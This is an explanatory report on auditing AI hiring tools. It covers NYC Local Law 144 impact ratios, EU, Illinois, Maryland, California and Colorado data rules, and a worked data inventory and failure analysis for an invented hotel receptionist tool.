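New York City requires audits under Local Law 144 of 2021, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Before an employer uses a tool that largely determines or replaces a person's judgment in hiring or promotion, an independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit. Cen and Alur list penalties of up to $1,500 per violation.

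The employer or vendor may pay the auditor, but the auditor must have no financial interest in either company and must not have helped build or use the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have a separate ratio.

The calculation uses selection rates for tools that pick applicants, and for tools that give scores it uses the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. Using the median can make a gap look smaller than it is when an employer selects only high scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores 0.2 standard deviations apart, and scores in each group follow a bell curve. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score as high as the top fifth of the higher-scoring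 group, the ratio is 0.74.

Under Local Law 144, no audit result counts as a failure. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a statistical test, in which someone decides beforehand what to presume, who has to disprove it and how strong the evidence must be, none of which the law specifies.

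### Historical data, test data and missing answers

Under the 2023 rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an audit should normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool. Several employers can share an audit that pools their data, but an employer can rely on that audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling makes the ratios more reliable because the samples are larger, but it can also hide a serious disparity at one employer when twenty others have none.

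If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, an auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data other than historical data. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained it.

AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes a test of an interview-scoring tool using invented applicants, based on the New York requirements. The testers varied each applicant's stated sex and race while keeping the interview answers fixed, then calculated impact ratios from the scores. Because the language model's output varied from run to run, they also had to work out how many times to repeat the test.

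If the scores in such a test differ by more than random variation, the stated sex or race must be affecting them. But real applicants from different groups may also differ in accent, phrasing, equipment or the kind of experience they can describe. Fixed answers remove those differences, so a tool could have a ratio of 1 in the test and a much lower one in use. Historical data include the differences, but an auditor can't tell from the ratio whether the tool or the applicants' qualifications caused a gap.

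Historical data are also incomplete, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Under the rules, auditors leave these people out of the ratios, and the summary must include how many there were. The department has said that auditors may not guess the missing information, which avoids the errors the British regulator found when vendors inferred gender and ethnicity from names. But leaving people out can also distort the result.

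Suppose 1,000 people apply and 300 do not state their sex.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 200 of 400 (50%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Applicants who did not | 35 of 100 | 40 of 200 | Not calculated |
| Everyone | 235 of 500 (47%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 0.74 |

The published ratio would be 0.90, with a note that the calculation excluded 300 people. A reader could see that the figure was uncertain, but not whether it was too high or too low. The auditor may also exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but small groups may never get a ratio.

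### How many employers complied

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition because a recruiter gave other evidence at least as much weight. Outsiders can't check that decision. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", since a missing report could mean that the employer had broken the law or that the law didn't apply. An employer with an embarrassing ratio also had some incentive to conclude that it didn't need an audit.

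For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. People disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting data from vendors and employers, and a legal right to an audit summary is of limited use if the auditor can't get the records behind it.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible relied largely on complaints and had received only two. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, particularly since applicants often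 don't know that a tool has scored them.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

Even a complete and accurate New York audit reveals very little about the data this kind of software collects. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from each applicant's group and result, without seeing the recording, the features or the scoring rule.

If one employer selected programmers with a coding exercise and another with a score for smiling, and each passed 50% of men and 45% of women, both would publish a ratio of 0.90. That figure wouldn't show which employer tested coding and which scored smiles. Similarly, HireVue could have removed facial analysis from its assessments without changing their ratios, if the groups' pass rates had stayed the same.

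A low ratio between two groups' pass rates doesn't show what caused the difference. If women pass a video assessment at 0.7 times the men's rate, the difference might come from the questions, the transcripts, vocal pitch or the labels used in training. An auditor with access to the model could remove one input at a time and score the same applicants again. If the ratio rose to 0.9 without pitch, pitch would be the likely cause. The auditor would still need separate evidence about job performance to know whether the remaining inputs were worth using.

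Rhea and colleagues warn that auditors who let the law set the scope of their audits are likely to miss important risks. Local Law 144 separately requires employers to disclose, online or on request, what type of data a tool collects and where the data come from, but the required bias calculations don't test whether that description is true. Researchers learned more about Humantic AI's inputs by sending it a nearly blank page than they could have from impact ratios.

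## Legal limits on collection and duties to keep records

Privacy laws limit what employers may collect from applicants and how long they may keep it, but discrimination and product-safety laws require employers and vendors to keep some records for years. An auditor has to check both that a tool holds no data it shouldn't have and that the required records exist.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions

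Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An applicant can't waive the ban by consenting. The ban's wording doesn't mention applicants, but *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extends it to candidates during selection and hiring, because employers already have power over them at that stage. The guidelines are not binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still read the Act differently.

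The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The table applies the Commission's examples to hiring.

| What the software does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Notes that an applicant smiled | No |
| Concludes from the smile that the applicant is happy | Yes |
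| Detects an angry attitude in the voice | Yes |
| Infers anxiety from typing rhythm | Yes |
| Infers anger from the words of a chat message | No |
| Detects that the applicant is tired | No |

The ban does not cover text because the content of a message is not a measurement of the writer's body. The Commission gives the example of software that analyzes the tone of an article. The same reasoning should apply to an interview transcript, as long as the software doesn't also use the audio. The distinction does not depend on accuracy, since software can misread anger in a message as easily as in a face.

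A vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The ban would probably cover "enthusiasm" inferred from a smile, since the Act lists excitement as an emotion. Conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion, so the ban may not cover a tool that infers it from facial movements without labeling the movements as fear or joy.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is also unclear whether the ban covers tools that detect emotions only as a secondary function, such as software that monitors students during a test. Software that watches applicants for signs of cheating raises the same question. The Forum also doubts that the ban covers intentions, which the Act mentions in its definition of emotion recognition but not in the ban. The Commission thinks the ban covers both emotions and intentions. A tool that claims to detect an intent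 to deceive from an applicant's gaze would escape the ban only if the Forum is right.

### When a face video becomes biometric data

A stored interview video is personal data, but it generally becomes biometric data only when software measures the face. Laws differ on which measurements count.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, such measurements are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. They get the strictest protection, as "special-category" data, only if the purpose is to identify the person. The AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require identification, so a measurement of a smile can be biometric under that Act's emotion ban but ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

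Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints, but not photographs. In the Deyerler case, HireVue argued that the law doesn't cover a face scan if nobody uses it to identify anyone. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a federal judge rejected this argument at an early stage of the case in February 2024 because the statute expressly includes face geometry. Later that year, a federal appeals court read the law more narrowly in a case against Meta, holding that the data must at least be capable of identifying someone.

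Maryland's law applies when an employer uses a facial recognition service to create a "facial template", a machine-readable pattern of someone's features, during a job interview.

| What happens to the video | Special-category data under the GDPR? | Biometric under the AI Act? | Covered by Illinois's biometric law? | Covered by Maryland's law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer stores it | Not normally | No | No | No |
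| Software measures smiles without identifying anyone | Not normally | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Software matches the face to an identity card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it happens during the interview |

A video can therefore become biometric data long after the interview if someone runs new software on it. An auditor checking for this needs to know every program that has processed the recordings, including programs run by the vendor's subcontractors.

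The Forum points out that, under the AI Act's introductory text, "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court did so strictly, the ban would not cover much of the emotion detection that the Commission considers illegal. That emotion detection could still break data-protection law. In a 2022 case that the Forum describes, the Hungarian regulator treated voice analysis at Budapest Bank as ordinary personal data but ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions.

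### Consent and deletion in Illinois and Maryland

Before collecting a face scan or voiceprint in Illinois, a company must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. These rules apply to vendors as well as employers.

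Employers in Illinois also have to follow the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020. An employer that asks applicants to record video and uses AI to analyze it must first tell them so, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The law doesn't define AI analysis, so it probably also covers tools that score only the transcript. The judge in the HireVue case held that the two Illinois laws impose "concurrent" obligations, so complying with one is not enough.

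Under the Illinois law, if an applicant asks for deletion, the employer has 30 days to delete the video, including backups, and tell everyone else with a copy to do the same. The law makes no exception for the federal rule that employers must keep hiring records for at least a year, so the two can conflict. It also lets employers share the videos only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant. An auditor evaluates the tool, not the applicant, so an employer may have no right to send an auditor copies.

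Illinois employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and don't get one to a state agency every year. Since January 2026, employers in the state have also had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, whatever the type of tool.

Maryland's 2020 law is much shorter. The applicant must sign a waiver stating their name, the date of the interview, that they agree to facial recognition, and whether they have read the waiver. The law doesn't cover voices, chats or games.

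### Data minimization and sensitive data in Europe and Britain

The GDPR and its British counterpart also restrict collection through the principle of data minimization, which lets an employer collect only data that are relevant and necessary for its purpose. If a tool scores only transcripts and no recruiter watches the videos, the employer has to explain why it recorded video rather than only sound. Employers can rarely rely on applicants' consent to justify the collection, because regulators doubt that people can refuse freely when a job is at stake.

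Special-category data also include information about health and ethnic origin. An employer needs an additional legal justification to use any special-category data. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 loosened the rules on decisions made entirely by software, but the law firm DLA Piper notes that the stricter rules still apply to decisions that use special-category data. In either case, applicants must be able to get a human review and contest the result.

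These restrictions make it harder to test for bias, since a vendor can't compare ethnic groups without data on ethnicity. The EU added Article 4a to the AI Act in 2026 to address this. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, vendors may "exceptionally" use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. According to RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, they may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. They must also pseudonymize the data (replace names with codes), document who has access, delete the data afterwards and not share it with other parties. The ban on sharing could prevent an outside auditor from getting the data needed to check the vendor's bias test.

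### What vendors in the EU will have to document

The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so their vendors will have to keep detailed records. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets practices for managing training, validation and testing data. Vendors must document where personal data came from, the original reason for collecting them, how the data were labeled, and what they are supposed to measure. They must also look for biases and gaps in the data. The vendor of an interview tool trained on ratings, for example, would have to state its assumption that raters' scores represent a skill.

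The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical file, which include:

- datasheets on the training data, with their origin, selection, labeling and cleaning
- the vendor's reasons for its main design choices
- the tool's accuracy for specific groups of people
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- changes to the system over its lifetime

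Vendors must keep this file for ten years after putting the tool on the market. Vendors and employers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Once the tool is in use, vendors must collect data on its performance throughout its lifetime, under the provisions in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organizations not to treat the change as a general pause, and the emotion ban still applies. But a vendor asked for its Annex IV file today can truthfully say that the law doesn't yet require one. Tools already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

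If a vendor builds a tool without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the testing data. This matters for AI interviewers that send instructions to another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which involved staff of an Italian bank, turns the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions about such a tool, and finds that the tool's vendor might not be able to answer all of them. The model's developer must give full technical documentation only to regulators, and the vendor gets a high-level summary. Under the Act, the two companies are expected to fill the gap with a written agreement, but the developer usually has more bargaining power. The employer must explain the tool's role to applicants who ask, and depends on what the vendor passes on.

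No outside body has to check a recruitment tool before it goes on sale, because the Act lets vendors assess their own compliance.

### American records

Federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year after making the record or the decision, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines called for much more detail from employers whose selection methods had an adverse impact. A validation file was to describe the job analysis, the sample, the measures of job performance, the results and the alternatives considered. For each person in the study, it was also to include the test score, performance score, age, sex, race or ethnic group, and each rater's ratings, but no names or Social Security numbers. An auditor can use such a file to recalculate a correlation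 instead of relying on the vendor's figure, and to check how far the raters agreed. Federal agencies are now less likely to ask for one, since an April 2025 executive order made adverse-impact cases a low priority, but applicants can still sue.

California has the rule best suited to newer tools. Since October 2025, its civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. The regulations expressly cover games that measure reaction time and software that analyzes facial expressions, voices or word choice in online interviews. Employers must keep both the data that go into a tool and the data it produces. An employer that followed HireVue's recommendation to keep applicants' data for two years, and had no other copy, would delete the data two years too early.

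The California rule also covers data used to develop or customize a tool for a particular employer. If a vendor trains a game on an employer's staff, the employer must keep the staff's results. The rule doesn't clearly cover the training data for a model that the vendor sells unchanged to every customer.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state published draft rules on August 11 and took comments until at least October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making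 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1.

Vendors must tell employers about a tool's known limitations and, as far as they know, the categories of data used to train it. Vendors and employers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. The law's examples of these records are version numbers, changelogs and update notices, and don't include recordings or bias tests. The 2024 law would also have required vendors to report known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovery, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

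When a tool has materially influenced a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role to the applicant. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name and version, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can correct factual errors, but the law doesn't require employers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". An applicant could therefore have "a team of nine" changed to "five" in a transcript, but not a conscientiousness score of 40. They can also request a human review where "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, which presumably includes the interview recording. The draft rules also specify who is qualified to do the review, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

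The law covers only jobs that could create an employer-employee relationship, so it may not apply to interviews for contract work, such as Mercor's. It also exempts some fraud-prevention technology, and a vendor might try to claim this exemption for software that looks for cheating. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### What applicants can obtain

In the EU and Britain, applicants can ask an employer for a copy of their personal data, and the employer normally has a month to respond. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an accountancy exam, that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an applicant should be able to get an interview recording, its transcript and the scores. But British law exempts answers that candidates record during an exam from these requests, and it defines exams to include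 tests of skill or ability, so an employer might use the exemption to withhold a game log.

If software alone makes the decision, the applicant is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't withhold this information just by calling it a trade secret. The company has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

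Most American applicants have no comparable right, but California's privacy law lets applicants to larger businesses request their data, including inferences about them. The Colorado Privacy Act excludes job applicants, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, so the state's new law gives them rights they didn't have before.

### Who may see each record

| Record | Regulator | Employer | Applicant |
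|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Yes, on request | Instructions for use, and more if the contract provides for it | No |
| EU training and testing datasets | Yes, where necessary | Only by contract | Their own data, if still identifiable |
| Recordings, logs and scores in the EU | Yes | Yes, for its own applicants | Their own data |
| California automated-decision data | Yes, in an investigation | Yes | Their own data, if the privacy law covers the employer |
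| US validation file | Yes, on request | Yes, if it ran or obtained the study | Usually only through a lawsuit |
| Colorado description of training data | Yes, when enforcing the law | Yes | No, only the types and sources of data the tool used about them |

A court can order a company to produce any of these records if they are relevant to a case, and often restricts who may read them. An independent auditor generally has no legal right to see them. Even under New York City's rule, which requires an audit, the auditor depends on what the employer and vendor supply.

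The GDPR requires a vendor that handles data on an employer's behalf to allow audits by the employer or an auditor the employer appoints. This right covers compliance with data-protection duties, not whether the scores predict anything. It also doesn't cover data the vendor uses for its own purposes, such as training a model for all its customers. The employer has to use the contract to secure access to anything else, preferably before it buys the tool, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract should also bind subcontractors and still apply after the employer stops using the tool.

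### Trade secrets and applicants' privacy

Vendors often object that an audit would expose trade secrets. The objection is reasonable for source code, model weights and a game's scoring key, which would be useless if applicants knew it. It is much weaker for a list of what data the vendor collects, where the data comes from and how long the vendor keeps it. HireVue has continued to operate after publishing the size of its training set, the structure of its scoring model and the score gaps between groups. Colorado lets vendors withhold trade secrets but requires them to tell the employer when they do.

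The usual answer is secure inspection. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, works on the vendor's computers and takes away only the results. Because the vendor controls the computers, it might, even by accident, provide a different version of the model from the one employers use. The auditor can check for this by rescoring a sample of past applicants and comparing the results with the scores in the employer's records.

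Vendors also object that applicants never agreed to let an auditor see their data. For scores and game results, the vendor can provide a pseudonymized extract, with codes instead of names. The auditor might still identify someone from an unusual combination of details, such as age and branch if only one applicant at a small branch is over 60, so the extract should give age ranges and leave out exact dates.

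Replacing a name with a code doesn't hide a face or a voice, so the auditor should inspect recordings securely, without taking copies. The auditor doesn't need to hear every recording. If 2% of a tool's transcripts are badly wrong, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. For ethnicity data held under Article 4a, the auditor could write the test and have the vendor run it, so only group totals leave the vendor's systems.

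## The data inventory an auditor should request

Sloane and colleagues' audit matrix has seven headings: the tool's name, its stage in the hiring process, its goal, its data, its function, the assumption behind it and the origins of that assumption. Under "data", the auditor compiles an "inventory of data types, datasets, and benchmarking datasets" used to train, test and run the tool. Sloane and colleagues recommend doing this by interviewing the developers and the hiring managers who use the tool, and by inspecting the data directly.

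They filled in the matrix for four products from public information. Their entry for Pymetrics lists the data as "gameplay scores from applicants and workers", which is about as much as an outsider could find out. It doesn't show how many workers played, who employed them or what the game recorded. An auditor with access to the vendor can ask for much more, and most of the questions are in three published guides.

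- *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) has questions for describing a single dataset. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet.
- The HR-RAI toolkit is the set of 488 questions that Punzi and colleagues drew from the EU's AI Act. It assumes a CV-screening tool that uses another company's language model without further training, so its data questions cover only testing. Its questions about logs and versions suit almost any hiring tool.
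- Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, lists the documents and evidence to look for, including data sources, recipients and retention periods. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned the checklist but does not necessarily endorse it.

None of the three goes into much detail about video, voices or games, so an auditor has to add those questions.

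The examples below involve an invented tool that a hotel chain uses to hire receptionists. Applicants answer a chatbot's questions, play a short game and then record a video interview. The tool scores the interview from its transcript.

### Training data

The vendor should complete a separate datasheet for each dataset, since the game and interview models were trained on data from different people. This is still standard advice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no training dataset should enter an organization's registry without a datasheet.

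The table shows the difference between answers an auditor can check and answers they can't, for the interview part of the hotel tool.

| Question | Too vague to check | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | "Proprietary sources" | 4,200 interviews with applicants to three British retailers |
| What did people agree to, and for what purpose? | "Full GDPR compliance" | The exact wording applicants saw, with its date |
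| When did the vendor collect the data? | "Recently" | March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Which jobs and countries do they cover? | "A global workforce" | Shop assistants in Britain |
| Who is in the data? | "A diverse sample" | Numbers by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, and how the vendor knows |
| What are the labels, and who made them? | "Expert ratings" | Ratings of "customer care" by two of 22 trained raters, with the rating guide and the raters' reliability |
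| What did the vendor leave out? | "Low-quality data" | 310 recordings with poor sound, with numbers by group |
| Which existing models does the tool build on? | "State-of-the-art AI" | The name, version and supplier of the speech recognizer and the language model |

The useful answers show that the model learned from shop assistants, so the vendor needs evidence that it also works for receptionists. They also suggest that applicants may have agreed to let a retailer assess them, but not to let the vendor build a product from their interviews. Gebru and colleagues ask whether people could later withdraw their consent. They also ask for its exact wording, which matters here because a vendor's summary might not distinguish between the two uses.

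They also ask whether each piece of information was observed, reported by the person or inferred by a model. This matters most for demographic make-up, because guessing people's groups from their names can hide a disparity.

An auditor should ask separately about the 310 missing recordings. If most of them came from people with older phones, the model had little training data from such applicants, and a description of the remaining 4,200 recordings would not show this.

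An auditor may want to replay the original recordings to check the transcripts and ratings, but the vendor may have been right to delete them. As a compromise, Galdon Clavell suggests a policy of keeping a sample of the training data for audits. The vendor should choose the sample at random before deleting the rest, because otherwise it could keep only the clearest recordings.

Some answers will be "unknown". Gebru and colleagues accept that answer, and gave it themselves when they wrote a datasheet for a dataset other people had made. It is better for a vendor to admit that nobody recorded the speakers' ages than to estimate them afterwards.

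### Testing data

The auditor first needs to know how the vendor kept testing data separate from training data. The ICO found that vendors usually did this by marking each record "train" or "test", or by using separate databases. One vendor had tried to divide its whole database this way, but it was unclear how it kept the parts separate in practice.

Even a clear division between training and testing data can be wrong if it splits one person's answers between the two. Suppose each person in the hotel tool's data answered three questions, and the vendor divided the answers at random. Many people would then have two answers in the training data and one in the testing data. A model that had learned something about those particular speakers would look more accurate than it would be with strangers. The vendor should therefore divide the data by person.

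Information can also leak when a vendor uses all its data to decide which features to keep, and only then sets some aside for testing. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists, warns against this. The inventory should give the dates when the vendor set aside the test data and when it chose the features.

For any benchmark dataset, the auditor should get the name, version and number of people included, and find out whether it is public. A language model's training data may have included a public benchmark, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

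The HR-RAI questions cover whether each group in the vendor's sample is large enough. If 30 of the people in a test belong to one group and half of them pass, the margin of error for that group's pass rate is about 18 percentage points. With 300 people, it is about 6 points. An inventory should therefore give the number of people in every group, including groups that were too small for a result.

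Recording conditions matter as much as numbers. If the vendor tested its interview model on recordings from a quiet university studio, the result doesn't show how well the model works on recordings made with a phone in a shared kitchen. The auditor should ask which devices, microphones, noise levels and connection speeds the test covered, or at least how the vendor chose them.

The vendor should also provide a dated list of every version of the model it tested, including failed and abandoned versions. If it tests 20 versions of a useless model separately at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 64%. An auditor who sees only the report on that version would have no reason to doubt it.

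### Operational data

The records should let an auditor trace each applicant's recording through to the decision. They should include the raw recording or proof of its deletion, the features, the inferences, the score, the pass mark and the outcome. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the logs contain enough detail, such as times, model versions and stages, to reconstruct each event, and whether they also include the full content. With only the details, an auditor can prove that the tool scored an interview at 10:14, but not what material it scored.

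The inventory should show when each pass mark and model version was in use. If the hotel chain raised its pass mark from 3.0 to 3.2 halfway through a campaign, two applicants with the same score could have had different results. For each important change, the HR-RAI questions ask for the old and new versions, the time, the reason, the person responsible and the parts of the system affected.

Human overrides show how much influence recruiters have. Suppose 3,851 of the hotel chain's applicants score below the pass mark and recruiters advance 31 of them anyway, or 0.8%. Recruiters may have reviewed every file carefully and nearly always agreed with the software, or they may have opened only 31 files. A log of which files they opened, and for how long, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

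The inventory should cover missing data as well as collected data. For each stage, the auditor needs to know what happens when a recording is silent, a connection fails or an applicant stops halfway. The tool might offer another attempt, send the case to a person, leave the score blank or give a zero. A blank and a zero can look the same in a spreadsheet if the export software turns blanks into zeros.

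The inventory should list retention, reuse and recipients separately for each data type, because these are rarely the same across a whole tool. For example, the vendor may delete videos after a year but keep transcripts for three. The ICO says an employer's instructions to a vendor should specify what data it processes, how and why, as well as the output, storage, retention period, recipients and safeguards. If such instructions exist, the auditor can use them as a first draft of the inventory.

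### Questions for each kind of recording

| Data | What to request | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Every program that has analyzed the images; whether the camera is optional; what happens to practice recordings and takes the applicant discards | A vendor may not score faces but may still measure or keep them |
| Voice | The speech recognizer's version and language setting; error rates by group; any vocal features; the confidence level below which a person listens | A new recognizer can change scores even if the scoring model stays the same |
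| Chat | Both sides of the conversation; reply times; the instructions to the language model and its settings; unfinished chats; text the applicant typed but never sent | Applicants may get different questions, and some software can record drafts |
| Games | Every event in the log; the device; touch or mouse; practice rounds; earlier attempts; extra time for disabled players | These can affect timing and errors without saying anything about the applicant's ability |
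| Monitoring | Every alert rule and threshold; false-alarm rates; snapshots and identity documents; who reviewed each alert and what they decided | An alert can lead to rejection without affecting the score |

For language models, Punzi and colleagues ask whether every candidate gets the same documented instructions. They also ask about settings such as "temperature", which controls how much the model's output varies between runs. The auditor needs the instructions and the settings to reproduce a score.

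### A sample inventory

The table is a short version of what the hotel tool's vendor might supply. A real inventory would include a datasheet for each entry about training or testing.

| | Chatbot | Game | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | None; it follows fixed rules | 2,400 American volunteers on desktop computers, 2022 | 4,200 applicants to British retailers, 2021–22 |
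| **Labels** | None | Scores on a standard attention test | Ratings of "customer care" |
| **Outside models** | None | None | A speech recognizer and a language model |
| **Testing data** | 50 scripted chats | 600 other volunteers | 500 interviews from a university studio |
| **Groups in the test** | Not checked | Sex and age | Sex and ethnicity |
| **Raw recording** | Messages and their times | Clicks and their times | Video with sound |
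| **Features** | Answers to six questions | Error rate and median reaction time | Transcript, as a list of numbers |
| **Inference** | Eligible or not | "Attention", 0 to 100 | "Customer care", 1 to 5 |
| **Pass mark** | Must accept weekend shifts | 40 | 3.0 |
| **If data are missing** | Chat closes after 48 hours | Score of 0 | No score; applicant does not advance |
| **Human overrides** | Not possible | No log | 31 |
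| **Current version** | March 2026 | Unknown | June 2026 |
| **Retention** | Two years | Indefinite, "anonymized" | One year |
| **Reuse** | None | Improving the game | "Service improvement" |
| **Recipients** | Messaging company | None | Transcription company, language-model supplier, cloud host |

An auditor can find several problems here before seeing any applicant's data. The game's volunteers all used desktop computers, but many people applying for hotel work will probably play on a phone. Tapping a small screen may take a different amount of time from clicking a mouse. A player whose connection fails gets a zero, the same score as someone who paid no attention.

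The game's label is an attention test, so the vendor still has to show that attention, as the game measures it, is related to good reception work. The interview's label is closer to the job, but the vendor tested the model on studio recordings and didn't check how it performed for disabled speakers.

The tool also records video, although it scores only words, so the auditor should ask whether recruiters watch the recordings. "Service improvement" could mean anything from fixing a broken upload button to training the next model, so the vendor has to specify which uses it covers.

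The chatbot's rule about weekend shifts could exclude people who can't work weekends because of their religion or because they care for relatives. Nobody can override the rule, and nobody has checked how it affects different groups. The auditor should ask the hotel chain whether the job requires every receptionist to work weekends.

### The recordings that never got a score

Suppose 8,000 people start the hotel chain's recorded interview, 6,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Some recordings fail, and the tool can't score them.

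| | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the interview | 6,000 | 2,000 | |
| Received a score | 5,880 (98%) | 1,600 (80%) | 0.82 |
| Advanced | 2,940 | 720 | |
| Advanced, as a share of those scored | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Advanced, as a share of those who started | 49% | 36% | 0.73 |

The impact ratio is 0.90 among people with scores, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold, and about 0.73 among everyone who started, which is below it. The scoring model treated the groups fairly similarly, but 20% of group B's recordings failed, compared with 2% of group A's. Group B's recordings therefore succeeded at about 0.82 times the rate of group A's, and multiplying 0.82 by 0.90 gives about 0.73.

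A vendor that supplied only its file of scores would give the auditor 7,480 rows and no sign that 520 people were missing. It could also truthfully report that the tool had scored 93.5% of interviews. Any difference in failure rates between groups appears only if the log records each interview when it starts and the vendor breaks down the failures by group.

The log should also show where each recording failed, because the remedy depends on it. If group B has slower internet connections on average, uploads may time out, and smaller video files might solve the problem. They wouldn't help if the recordings arrive but the speech recognizer can't produce a usable transcript. The log should also count any applicants who quit, under a separate code, so that the vendor can't classify every technical fault as a withdrawal.

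*Auditing AI systems in practice* includes a question about whether the channels that collect live data could fail, and advises estimating how a failure would affect the model. In hiring, the effect of a failure on the applicant matters even if the model never receives the data.

To break down failures by group, the employer needs to know which groups the affected people belong to. If the employer asks in an optional survey that appears only after a successful upload, the 520 people whose recordings failed will never see it. The employer could instead email the survey to everyone who started.

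The simplest remedy is to give those people another interview, by phone if necessary. If they all took part and advanced at the same rates as others in their group, 60 more people from group A and 180 more from group B would advance. The rates among starters would then be 50% and 45%, and the ratio would return to 0.90.

### How to check the answers

Vendors' records are sometimes wrong without intent to deceive. In one ICO audit, a vendor had documented its main design decisions but had not always followed them in practice. An auditor should therefore check the most important entries against evidence from another source.

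An auditor should compare the employer's counts with the vendor's. The employer's applicant tracking system should show how many people the employer invited and how many started. The vendor should have corresponding totals for recordings, transcripts, scores and decisions. For the hotel chain, comparing 8,000 starts with 7,480 scores takes a few minutes and shows that 520 interviews are missing. If the vendor charges for each interview, its invoices provide a third count.

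The auditor should trace individual applicants from recording to final score. The auditor, not the vendor, should pick the applicants, including some who advanced, some who didn't and some whose recordings failed. For each one, the auditor plays the recording, reads the transcript, reruns the scoring model and compares the result with the score in the employer's system. If the transcript has 180 words and the recording has 240, words were lost before scoring. If the rerun gives 3.4 and the employer's system has 2.9, the vendor may have supplied a different version of the model, or the model's output may vary from run to run. Rerunning the model several times will usually show which.

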